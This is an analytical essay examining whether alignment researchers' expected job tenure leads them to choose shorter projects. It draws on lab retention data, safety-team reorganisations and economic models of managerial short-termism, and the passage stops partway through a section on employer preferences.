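# Does expecting to leave a job soon make alignment researchers choose shorter projects?

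## What the claim says and what would test it

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems far more capable than today's. They work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at universities and non-profits, or on their own with grants. Some run experiments on existing models and publish within months, while others work on theories or methods that may take ten years to achieve their purpose.

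One explanation for the balance between fast and slow alignment research is that researchers change jobs often, and someone who expects to leave in a year or two has little reason to start a five-year project. If this is right, the field will neglect its slowest problems even where everyone agrees they matter, and longer contracts would help somewhat. Otherwise, longer contracts would mostly fund more of the same short projects. No published study seems to have tested the claim on alignment researchers, so any verdict has to rest on indirect evidence.

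### The claim as a chain

The claim is that alignment researchers expect to leave their jobs soon and lose the value of unfinished work when they leave, so they choose projects that finish sooner.

An invented example shows how much the claim depends on its middle link. A quick project takes one year and is worth 1. A long project takes four years, is worth 5, and yields nothing before the end. Over four years in one job, the long project wins, 5 to 4. If the researcher instead changes jobs after two years and continues the long project in the new job, it keeps only a share *p* of its value, because some of the code, data or colleagues stayed behind. The long project is then worth 5*p*. Four quick projects are still worth 4, since the researcher finishes two before the move and two after it. The long project wins only if *p* is above 0.8.

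That share is the project's *portability*, the part of its value that a researcher keeps, or can still bring about, after changing jobs. With full portability (*p* = 1), even moving every year would not affect a researcher's choice of project.

Some kinds of research are probably much easier to continue after leaving a job than others. A mathematician can keep working on a theory, but someone who studies the internals of a company's unreleased model loses access to it. So if the claim holds, expecting to leave soon should discourage long projects on company models more than long mathematical ones.

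The last link assumes that researchers choose their own projects. If a manager assigns the projects, the manager's plans matter more, and a researcher's intention to leave may have little effect on project length.

### Payoff horizon, risk, novelty and difficulty

The *payoff horizon* of a project is the time from starting it to the result that makes it worth doing. A project can have a long payoff horizon, be risky, or be original without having either of the other two properties.

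Risk is the chance that the project fails. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) describes how the company's team for studying the insides of AI models explores new ideas. The team tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction works, and drops it if nothing promising appears. Each exploration is very short and quite likely to fail. A project that collected the same measurements on every new model for six years would be long but carry almost no risk.

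Novelty is how far a project departs from earlier work, and a novel project can be quick. The same team recommends little-explored settings, such as the newest models, because the easy discoveries there have not yet been made. Difficulty is how much skill and effort a project requires, and a hard proof may take the right person only a month.

The distinction matters because people who study scientists rarely know how long a project was supposed to take. They have publication lists and citation counts, which are better for estimating novelty or risk. If such a study finds that researchers on short contracts write less original papers, that supports the claim only to the extent that original work also takes longer, which requires separate evidence.

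Even with perfect records, a test would have to deal with the difficulty of foreseeing what research will lead to. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had the theories. This is a fair objection to choosing research by its expected payoff. For the present question, it mostly means that a test should measure the horizon the researcher expected at the start, since only that could have influenced the choice.

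### Which tenure

The claim is about *expected remaining tenure*, meaning how much longer a researcher thinks they will stay in their present job. Public data more often show *elapsed tenure*, meaning how long current employees have already been there, and the two can differ greatly. A company that doubles its staff every year and never loses anyone will still have half its people in their first year. Two-year retention, the share of a group of hires still employed two years after joining, is a closer measure, but it shows whether earlier hires stayed, not how long present staff expect to stay.

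How long a team or project lasts is separate from both of these. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into pieces that people can understand. They then cut the work back because it had not proved useful enough, but the team carried on. In other cases, colleagues continue an agenda after its founder has left. The founder may lose the credit but still get the result they cared about, so portability depends partly on what a researcher wants from the work.

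### Three kinds of research

A *quick empirical project* is an experiment on existing models that can produce a paper within about a year, and often much sooner. For example, Anthropic pays research fellows for four months to do an empirical project and aim for a public output such as a paper. Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in earlier rounds produced papers.

Google DeepMind's team gives a simplified account of one such project, which it supervised at MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a language model learns when its developers train it to reason at length. They compared the model before and after that training, word by word. The two versions mostly agreed, and the large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders.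 When the researchers supplied the "Wait" themselves, the untrained version reconsidered fairly well, which suggested the training mainly teaches a model *when* to reconsider. To check, they let the untrained version write and used the trained one only to signal when to reconsider. This combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. Each stage produced something to report, and a few months is a realistic length for the project. In another MATS project, led by Christina Lu, the researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found their main result.

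*Agent foundations* is mathematical and conceptual work on what agents, goals and reasoning are, meant to support alignment. One example is research on abstractions and concepts, which the survey website Shallow Review lists on its *Theory* page. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposed that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small summary of their state. From far away, for example, little about a gas matters beyond its energy, volume and number of molecules. He also hypothesized that human concepts are such summaries, and that many different kinds of mind would arrive at the same ones. If so, people could translate between their own concepts and an AI's. AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) presents the work as a route to understanding agency.

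Wentworth's final goal was an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and writes them out in a standard form, which he compared to a thermometer. The steps toward it were to develop methods for computing abstractions in simulations, then test whether trained models learn them, then prove theorems about which systems learn which abstractions. He planned at least six months of work, funded by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and paused after about six months to review his progress in a project update.

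More than four years after the announcement, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about translation. Two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but each explains them with its own hidden variable. Each hidden variable accounts for everything the observations have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The first agent can be sure that its variable Λ is a function of the second agent's variable, whatever that may be, exactly when one could also work out Λ from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. The condition is necessary because the second agent might use X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable. Temperature is the standard example. You can work it out from either half of a gas at equilibrium, and once you know it, the details of one half give you no further information about the other.

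This result is finished and publishable, but it is still some way from a practical measuring tool. The variables it describes do not always exist, and the theorem does not show how to find them in the real world. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, by another agent-foundations researcher who has been independent since 2022, compares the stage and scope of the work to starting a PhD. The length of a PhD seems a sensible lower bound on how long work in this area takes to produce useful results.

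*Ambitious interpretability* is the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks completely enough to explain their behaviour from their internals. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described his group's research at the time as a foundation for that longer-term aim. One example is the search for circuits, the sets of components inside a network that together produce a given behaviour. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes progress in this search. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words), each with 64 channels, but left other parts of the network unexplained. By late 2025 the OpenAI team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels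 and neurons.

The essay concedes that the comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because the team trained new models to be easy to interpret instead of taking apart existing ones. The next milestone it names is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest available measures of understanding. One commenter who supports the agenda thinks "promising" should mean that it could produce results given ten years of effort, perhaps with much help from AI.

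Both slow agendas produce papers along the way. That complicates the claim, because a researcher with two years left could do one stage of a ten-year agenda and leave with a respectable publication. It also makes work on slow agendas harder to count, since a paper about small circuits looks much like a quick empirical project on a publication list. Only its purpose marks it as part of a *multi-year agenda*, a line of research whose main result is expected only after several years. Similarly, Wentworth committed to six months at a time, a small fraction of his agenda's horizon.

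### Three explanations for the same pattern

If a survey found that alignment researchers who expect to leave their jobs soon work on shorter projects, the finding would have at least three possible explanations.

Tenure may shape choice, as the claim has it. The same person, given a longer stay, would pick a longer project.

Or there may be a *selection effect*, where different kinds of people enter different jobs. Someone who likes fast experiments applies to places that run them, and may also change jobs often. Employers also select if they hire for speed. Someone with this preference would keep running fast experiments even on a ten-year contract.

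Alternatively, a third cause may shorten both the time people expect to stay in a job and the projects they choose. The obvious candidate is the belief that very advanced AI will arrive soon, which could make people drop slow research and also move to wherever they think the decisive work is happening. But this belief doesn't necessarily justify dropping slow research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even an unfinished agenda keeps some value, because capable AI systems could later take it up.

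These explanations are hard to separate in the four-month fellowship. Nobody can finish a five-year agenda in four months, so tenure limits the choice of project. But the programme also calls for empirical work with a public output, and it presumably attracts people who want to do that.

Google DeepMind's team is a more interesting case because it moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering while its members kept their jobs. The team's summary gives three reasons: models had become capable enough to raise new questions, progress on the ambitious goal had been disappointing, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter. None of these concerns how long anyone expects to stay. The team also wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five, but it says it would favour quick feedback even if human-level AI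 were twenty years away. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, since few people would write in a team document that they may soon leave. Still, these reasons are a good explanation for the shift towards shorter projects, and they don't involve tenure.

Short projects and short stays could both be common in the field without being linked. A belief in quick feedback could make projects short across the whole field, while something unrelated, such as competing job offers, makes stays short. To support the claim, evidence has to show that project length *varies* with expected tenure, between similar people or within one person's career. Even then, project length could be affecting tenure, because someone who has just finished a project is freer to leave.

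### The ideal test

An expensive, long-running experiment could settle most of this. A funder would recruit, say, two hundred alignment researchers who had all agreed beforehand to accept either a two-year or a six-year contract, then assign the contracts by lottery. The lottery would control for selection and for beliefs about AI, because both groups would contain about the same mix of temperaments and forecasts.

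Everything else about the jobs would have to match, including pay, computing power, colleagues, freedom to choose projects, and how often anyone reviews the work. The short contracts should not be renewable, since people hoping for renewal might write quick papers to impress the reviewers, which would be an effect of evaluation rather than of expecting to leave. The funder should also guarantee the two-year group an income for the remaining four years. Otherwise, that group might avoid slow work only because they are worried about money.

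Before starting, each researcher would write down what they planned to do and when they expected the main result. Judges who did not know the contract lengths would score each plan's horizon, risk, novelty and difficulty separately. The researchers would also report every year how long they expected to stay, because a six-year contract changes little for someone who expects to leave for a rival soon. The analysis would keep people who left early in the group the lottery assigned them to. The funder would follow everyone after they left, to see whether people from the two-year group took up long agendas elsewhere.

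A second lottery could test whether tenure matters because leaving destroys unfinished work. It would give a random half of each group the right to take their code, data and model access to their next job. If this explanation is right, the six-year group should choose longer projects, and the gap in project length should be smaller among people who can take their work with them. If the longer contracts raised expected tenure but projects stayed just as short, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

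Recruiting participants might be harder than funding the trial. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* page estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on that entire agenda, so a trial of two hundred people would have to draw mostly on those who already do quick empirical work. Some of them might have no long project in mind to choose.

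## How long researchers at AI labs stay

The best public figures show that most new hires at AI companies are still there at the end of their second year. These figures cover all employees, not alignment researchers in particular.

The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, put the share of employees who stayed at least two years at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta.

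Press accounts differ on whom these percentages describe. SignalFire measured the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, wrote of employees "hired over the last two years", which would include people who had joined the week before and had hardly had time to leave. If only 80% of that group remained, staff would be leaving roughly twice as fast as SignalFire's definition implies. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, which is compatible with SignalFire's definition.

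SignalFire relied on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update. Someone who has quit without changing their profile still counts as an employee, so the figures may be somewhat too high. SignalFire also has a commercial interest, because it uses the same database to help the companies it invests in recruit staff. The figures cover salespeople and recruiters as well as scientists. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page.

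SignalFire's next annual report, the *State of Talent Report* (2026), has no two-year retention figures for the AI labs. It puts attrition at twelve large technology companies at about 9% for engineers and about 13% for sales and design staff. If the labs are similar, their technical staff stay longer than the company-wide averages suggest, but most of the twelve companies are not AI labs.

Rankings also depend on the measure used. In August 2025, three months after Meta came last of the four on retention, SignalFire named it "Best in Show" among large technology companies, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). Meta had gained two engineers for every one it lost over the previous year. A company can do well on that ratio by hiring many people, even if many leave. Semafor also cautions that Anthropic and OpenAI are too new for their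 retention to be assessed well.

### Why fast growth makes stays look short

Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the movement of skilled workers, has newer data on technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people at ten companies, compiled from public information in August 2026. The analysis covers research scientists, research engineers and similar roles, and leaves out managers, interns and non-technical staff. Its sample is much closer to the relevant population than SignalFire's, though it doesn't separate out safety researchers.

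Zeki found that research and engineering headcount had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic and OpenAI, growth this fast would keep the time current staff have worked there short even if almost nobody left.

A simple model shows how large this effect is. Suppose headcount grows at a steady rate *g*, and every employee leaves at the same yearly rate λ, however long they have been there. The company hired fewer people *a* years ago than it does today, by a factor of e^(−*ga*), and only a share e^(−λ*a*) of those people remain. The number of current staff with an elapsed tenure of *a* years is therefore proportional to e^(−(*g*+λ)*a*), which gives these averages:

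mean elapsed tenure = 1 / (*g* + λ)

mean full stay = 1 / λ

Two-year retention gives the leaving rate, λ. If 80% remain after two years, then e^(−2λ) = 0.8 and λ is about 0.11. Growth of 152% a year multiplies headcount by 2.52, so *g* is ln 2.52, or about 0.92. The table combines figures from SignalFire and Zeki using the model above. Neither source makes this calculation itself.

| Company | Two-year retention | Yearly growth | Leaving rate λ | Mean elapsed tenure | Mean full stay |
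|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 152% | 0.11 | 1.0 years | 9 years |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 27% | 0.12 | 2.8 years | 8 years |
| OpenAI | 67% | 97% | 0.20 | 1.1 years | 5 years |

Anthropic and OpenAI have almost the same mean elapsed tenure, but in the model, people stay nearly twice as long at Anthropic. Because the model's leaving rate is constant, the last column also shows how much longer an average current employee would stay. A typical employee at Anthropic would have been there for one year and would stay another nine.

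The nine-year figure is rough, because it assumes that a leaving rate observed over two years holds indefinitely. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so no one has yet worked there that long. The rate could easily rise, for example if staff wait for a stock market listing and then sell their shares and leave. If it doubled after the second year, the mean stay would fall to about 5.4 years at Anthropic and 3.3 at OpenAI. Someone who had already stayed two years would expect to stay only two more if the rate rose to about 4.5 times its early level at Anthropic, or 2.5 times at OpenAI, which is possible but would be a big change.

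The model also combines SignalFire's data on all staff with Zeki's data on technical staff from different years. Zeki's ratios of arrivals to departures offer a partial check. The model puts this ratio at (*g* + λ)/λ, or about 9 for Anthropic and 4.4 for OpenAI. In 2025 Zeki counted 22 arrivals per departure at Anthropic and 5.7 at OpenAI. Either technical staff were leaving more slowly than SignalFire's figures imply, or hiring that year was faster than its recent average.

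Google DeepMind looks less stable. Its ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Slower hiring would also lower the ratio, so the fall doesn't by itself show how much faster people are leaving. If the company were still growing at 27% a year, a ratio of 2 would imply a leaving rate of about 0.24 per year and a mean stay of about four years. With slower growth, the same ratio would imply a longer stay.

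Researchers who leave a lab usually stay in the field. Of those who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Zeki's analysis, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Some may have been able to continue their research there, though probably without their old code and models.

### Safety teams may be different

A low average departure rate across a company could hide a team that people are leaving quickly. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work). He said only about 16 remained by late August 2024.

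By Kokotajlo's count, a group of 30 safety researchers lost about 14 people in roughly eight months. At the company-wide leaving rate of 0.20, it would have lost about four. If Kokotajlo was right, safety researchers were leaving several times faster than other staff, and a researcher who watched it happen could reasonably have expected a short stay.

But this is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. It also covers an unusual period, after the board briefly dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, in which both leaders of OpenAI's main long-term safety team resigned. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how long safety researchers normally stay, at OpenAI or anywhere else.

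More people left OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, among those who had gone by mid-August. Such lists leave out the people who stayed, so they can't be used to calculate a leaving rate. Heidecke had joined in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, and stayed about five years, the last two as head of safety systems.

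### When the project ends before the job

A lab can also move researchers off a project while they keep their jobs. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is probably the most famous long project at any AI lab, though it is not alignment research. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* relays a July 2026 *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had broken up the team. Over the previous year, the company had moved most of the original authors to other work, such as nuclear fusion, genomics and projects based on its Gemini models. DeepMind confirmed the moves. Nearly a quarter of its full-time authors on the original papers had left the company.

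Nolan reports that Zeki counted more departures, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors. The two counts cover different sets of papers and authors. On either count, many people stopped working on AlphaFold without leaving DeepMind. Early in 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the system, moved to an internal team for improving AI coding. In June he announced that he was joining Anthropic.

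The breakup of DeepMind's AlphaFold team is weaker evidence that labs cut long projects short than it first appears. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, the team had lasted eight years and had largely done what DeepMind created it to do. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" asked Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group had pioneered related methods. A company spokesperson said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

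AlphaFold succeeded in about two years, despite its reputation as a long-horizon project. DeepMind began work on it in 2018, and its second version dominated the field's main blind test in 2020, though the team carried on for much longer. Most new hires at each of the four companies in SignalFire's data stay long enough for a two-year project.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is a better example of a long plan that ended early. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI set the team the goal of solving the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people within four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). By May 17, 2024, a little over ten months later, OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment as a separate team, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Kahn's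 *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reports that, according to people familiar with the team's work, it never received the promised computing resources.

It isn't clear whether the team ended because its leaders left or whether they left because it was ending. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran it, both resigned that May. But OpenAI said it had begun merging the work into other research teams "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), so the change may have started before they left. Some of the team's research continued after it ended. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

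The Mission Alignment team lasted longer. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that Altman announced on September 25, 2024, that Joshua Achiam would lead it, and that OpenAI later moved its seven employees to other teams. Panda (2026) relayed that news on February 12, 2026, in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, so the team lasted about 16 months. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so its closure is weak evidence about technical research.

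Other cases are less certain. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader resigned. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI closed its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, but OpenAI denies disbanding it. Teams that survive rarely make the news, so these examples probably make safety teams look more fragile than they are.

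Still, reorganisations could matter more than resignations. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI leaves at a rate of 0.20 a year, and reorganisations end their project at a rate of 0.5 a year, or once every two years on average. The reorganisation rate is invented. Their expected time on a project is then 1/(0.20 + 0.5), or about 1.4 years, even though they would stay at the company for five years on average. A contract that guaranteed they would never leave would raise their expected time on the project only to two years. To protect a slow project, the lab would have to promise to continue the project as well as to keep employing the researcher.

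Changes to a lab's projects can also drive researchers out. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the lab's turn towards Gemini had made it less appealing, and some researchers saw the change as displacing open-ended, long-horizon science. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, also linked the departures to tighter rules on publishing. Staff mentioned rivals' pay and shares too, so the turn towards Gemini was only one reason among several. But if people who want long projects leave when a lab stops supporting that work, the lab will end up with both shorter projects and more departures, even if nobody chose a short project because they expected to leave.

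### What researchers themselves expect

None of these figures measures how long researchers expected to stay. Someone who planned to stay for ten years but resigned after one had much more reason to start a slow project than someone who has spent six years at a lab while always expecting to leave within a year.

A survey could separately measure how likely alignment researchers think they are to be in the same job and on the same project in two years. It would have to be repeated, because expectations change. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 with a plan he believed in, but had begun to consider leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, and left the following April. For at least five months he may not have expected to stay long, but those months would look the same as any others in retention data.

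## What economic theory predicts

A simple model can show how strongly an expected departure should discourage slow projects. Economists who study managers have described several other reasons to prefer quick projects, and a few reasons to prefer slow ones.

### A simple model of leaving

Suppose a researcher leaves at a constant yearly rate λ. The chance that they are still in the job at time *t* is

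S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

A result due at time *t* is worth *v* if the researcher is still there to finish it. If they have left, it is worth only *pv*, where *p* is portability. When the researcher chooses a project, its expected value is therefore

*v* · [S(*t*) + *p* · (1 − S(*t*))]

The departure rate λ drops out of the formula if portability is full, but works like an interest rate if there is none. For each extra year of waiting, a result must then be worth about 12% more if two-year retention is 80%, 22% more if it is 67%, and 95% more if the average stay is 18 months.

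Suppose a researcher can spend four years either on one project, which yields nothing until it is finished, or on eight half-year papers, each worth 1. The table shows the long project's break-even value, which is the number of papers it must be worth for the researcher to be indifferent between the two options. The two retention rates are the company-wide figures for Anthropic and OpenAI. The 18-month average stay is invented to match the claim's assumption.

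| Leaving pattern | Chance of staying four years | Papers finished before leaving | Break-even value, *p* = 0 | Break-even value, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 100% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 80% stay two years | 64% | 6.3 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 67% stay two years | 45% | 5.2 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| Average stay of 18 months | 7% | 2.4 | about 34 | 9.7 |

If researchers can't take unfinished projects to their next job, the break-even value is the expected number of papers finished before leaving, divided by the chance of staying four years. Work begun in the next job doesn't affect this value, because researchers can start the same new work under either plan, even after losing an unfinished project.

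At the labs' retention rates, the risk of leaving would change the researcher's choice only when the options are fairly close in value. With 80% retention, the researcher would turn down a four-year project worth 9 papers but accept one worth 10, and few people can estimate the value of research that precisely. With an average stay of 18 months, they would turn down even a project worth 30 papers, which is the kind of neglect the claim describes.

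The effect grows quickly with project length. A ten-year project takes as long as 20 papers, and to break even it must be worth 36 papers at 80% retention, 61 at 67%, and about 2,000 with an average stay of 18 months. These figures assume that the leaving rate holds for ten years and that the project yields nothing until it is finished. With break-even values this high, almost nobody with a short expected stay would start an all-or-nothing project of that length, though neither slow alignment agenda is all-or-nothing.

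Reorganisations add to the effect. If they ended OpenAI projects at the invented rate of 0.5 a year used earlier, the break-even value of the four-year project would rise from 11.7 to 37.

Whether the researcher knows the leaving date also matters. Someone on a fixed two-year contract who can't take unfinished work with them would never choose the four-year project, however valuable it was. A two-year project would only need to be worth the four papers they would otherwise write. If they had no fixed date but stayed two years on average, the two-year project would need to be worth about six papers, because they might leave before finishing it. So a firm end date rules out very long projects but makes medium-length ones safer.

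### What protects slow work

With an 18-month average stay, a portability of 0.5 cuts the break-even value from 34 to 9.7. This assumes that a project has an even chance of surviving a move intact, and that the researcher starts something else if it doesn't. Suppose instead that a move always halves the value of unfinished work without shortening the time needed to finish it. The researcher could still write new papers at full value in the next job, so the break-even value would be higher, at about 14 even with only one move.

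Papers along the way also help. If the four-year project yields a paper at the end of each of its first three years, the final result has to be worth 21 papers instead of 34. That is still far more than the 5 it would have to be worth if nobody left. If the project yields six papers in its first three years, as many as quick work would, the final result has to be worth only 2.4. An agenda that produces regular papers therefore loses little when people move often. But researchers may choose only the parts of the agenda that produce papers.

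Colleagues can also preserve a project's value by finishing it after the researcher leaves. Suppose they have an 80% chance of doing so, and the researcher cares only about the result. With an average stay of 18 months, the break-even value is then 8.4, barely more than if nobody left. This accounts for the papers the colleagues could have written instead. If half the value to the researcher comes from doing the work personally, portability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the break-even value rises to 10.4.

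The model therefore predicts that expecting to leave soon strongly discourages long projects only among researchers who work alone, need the credit and can't take the project with them. The effect should be weak for those who mainly want the problem solved and have colleagues who would continue the work.

### Why trying something new takes security

The best-known economic argument for giving researchers job security is about new methods rather than long projects. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who, over two periods, can either use a familiar method with a known chance of success or try a new one.

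The new method is less likely to work at first, but a success would show that it is better than the familiar one. The worker can try the new method, then keep using it if it succeeds or return to the familiar one if it fails. Manso calls this plan exploration, and calls sticking with the familiar method exploitation.

In an invented example, a worker makes one attempt per period, using either a familiar method that succeeds half the time or a new one that is equally likely to be useless or to succeed 80% of the time. Over two periods, exploitation (using only the familiar method) gives 1 expected success. Exploration (trying the new method first) gives 0.4 in the first period. In the second, the worker keeps the new method if it succeeded and otherwise returns to the familiar one, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, for a total of 1.02. Over three periods, exploration gives 1.64 expected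 successes and exploitation gives 1.5. The advantage is larger because the worker has longer to use what they learned.

Now suppose the worker may leave after the first period and lose the benefit of what they learned. In the example, exploration is worthwhile only if the chance of staying is above 83%. This is the closest Manso's set-up comes to the claim about tenure. But knowledge of a method is often easy to take to a new job, and if the worker could use it there, the chance of leaving would be no reason to avoid exploring.

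Manso's main results concern an employer who wants exploration but sees only successes and failures, not which method the worker used. The worker can also shirk, which is easier than either method but less likely to succeed.

Paying for success in the first period, or punishing failure, encourages the worker to choose the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed straight away. The best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for early success and rewards success in the second period instead. A second success is more likely if the worker has found a better method, so it is better evidence of exploration than an early failure is. In the example, two successes in a row are 1.28 times as likely under exploration as under exploitation, while a failure in the first period is only 1.2 times as likely. When the new method is less likely to work, early failure can become the better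 evidence, and the best contract may even pay for it. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who does the reverse.

To encourage exploration, the employer also has to commit to a long contract in advance. A series of short contracts works just as well for familiar work, but for exploration it always costs the employer more and sometimes can't work at all. An employer who can pay only for the current period's result has to reward either early success, which encourages workers to use the familiar method, or early failure, which encourages them to shirk.

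Job security has a less certain effect. The threat of dismissal after a failure discourages shirking, but it also discourages exploration. Manso finds that when workers are more tempted to stick with a familiar method than to shirk, the employer should promise to keep some workers it would later prefer to dismiss. His examples are academic tenure and the protected years that universities often give researchers before it. He adds that explorers still need prompt feedback, because they have to know whether the new method worked before deciding what to do next.

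This supports only part of the claim about alignment researchers. Both methods in the model give a result every period, so the worker chooses how much risk to take, not how long to wait. *Time Horizon of Investments in the Resource Allocation Process* (Reilly, Souder and Ranucci, 2016), a review of nearly 130 management articles, also treats risk and waiting time separately.

Expecting to resign is also different from expecting to be dismissed, because a lab researcher who expects to leave for a better offer may already have all the security that Manso recommends. His argument applies better to people on short grants or fellowships whose next contract depends on early results. A ten-year contract with harsh annual reviews could discourage exploration more than a three-year contract with none.

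### Impressing the next employer

If rival labs hire people for their recent papers, a quick success still raises a researcher's expected pay, so an employer can't remove the incentive for early success just by changing its own contracts.

Narayanan (1985) described a similar motive in managers who know more about their own decisions than shareholders do. A manager may choose a project with quick profits, even at the shareholders' expense, to build a reputation and earn higher wages sooner. This motive can exist even if the manager doesn't expect to leave, since a better reputation can also bring a raise from the present employer.

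Narayanan found that this temptation is weaker for managers with more experience or longer contracts, and in riskier firms. The effect of contract length fits the claim about tenure, and the effect of experience suggests a way to tell the two motives apart. If reputation drives the choice, junior researchers should prefer shorter projects than senior researchers who expect to stay just as long, presumably because one more paper adds little to a long record. In the simple leaving model, experience matters only if it changes λ or *p*.

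Palley's *Managerial turnover and the theory of short-termism* (1997) deals directly with job changes. Pogach's *Short-Termism of Executive Compensation* (2015) also starts from the problem that a profitable project may outlast the manager who begins it. In his theory, shareholders themselves offer contracts that encourage short-sighted behaviour, because successive managers have conflicting interests. So even where turnover is the underlying cause of short projects, it may work through the employer's decisions. A researcher who expected to stay for twenty years would then face the same pressure to choose short projects as everyone else.

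Pressure for quick results can also affect how well people do a project rather than which one they choose. *Managerial Short-Termism, Turnover Policy, and the Dynamics of Incentives* (Varas, 2018) models a manager who can finish a project sooner by lowering its quality, which the employer can't fully observe. The employer responds by tying pay to long-term outcomes, and the best contract may involve no dismissal. An alignment researcher in a hurry could similarly stay on a long project but skip the checks that would show whether its results hold up. A study that recorded only which projects researchers chose would miss this.

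### How short stays could favour long projects

Wanting to look good quickly doesn't always lead people to choose quick projects. In *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects*, Bebchuk and Stole (1993) modelled managers who care about the share price in the near future as well as later. They found that whether these managers invest too little or too much in long-term projects depends on what investors can see.

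If investors can't see how much a company is investing for the long term, managers invest too little, because long-term spending lowers current profits and investors don't value spending they can't see. If investors can see the amount but not how productive it is, managers invest too much, because a large investment suggests that they have found something worth investing in.

Expecting to leave soon could make a long project *more* attractive. Funders and employers in alignment often know which agenda a researcher has announced but can't judge how well it is going. Announcing a ten-year plan could then immediately improve a researcher's reputation, and someone who expected to leave in two years would be gone before anyone knew whether the plan had worked. Publication requirements would limit this effect, since a researcher who publishes nothing in two years would probably have trouble finding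 the next job.

*Managerial Entrenchment, Reputation Building and the Optimality of Short-Term Projects* also reverses the usual prediction. In its model, managers choose long projects to build a reputation and short ones to make themselves hard to replace. Someone who plans to leave gains little from being hard to replace, so if the same motives apply to researchers, those about to leave should favour long projects.

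The form of pay also matters. Narayanan (1996), in *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon*, found that managers invest too little in the long term if paid entirely in cash and too much if paid entirely in shares, while a mixture of cash and restricted shares can produce the right amount. Lab employees often own shares, but this probably has little effect on slow alignment work, because much of that work would benefit the world without raising the company's share price.

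These models show that a preference for short projects doesn't follow from short-term motives alone, but they are weak evidence that a preference for long projects is common. Reilly and colleagues note that several authors have modelled excessive long-termism, but that people rarely report real examples.

### When the employer wants short projects

In the models so far, the person doing the work is mostly to blame for short projects. In Thakor's (2020) model, from *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, managers by contrast prefer long projects, and some firms insist on short ones for good reasons.

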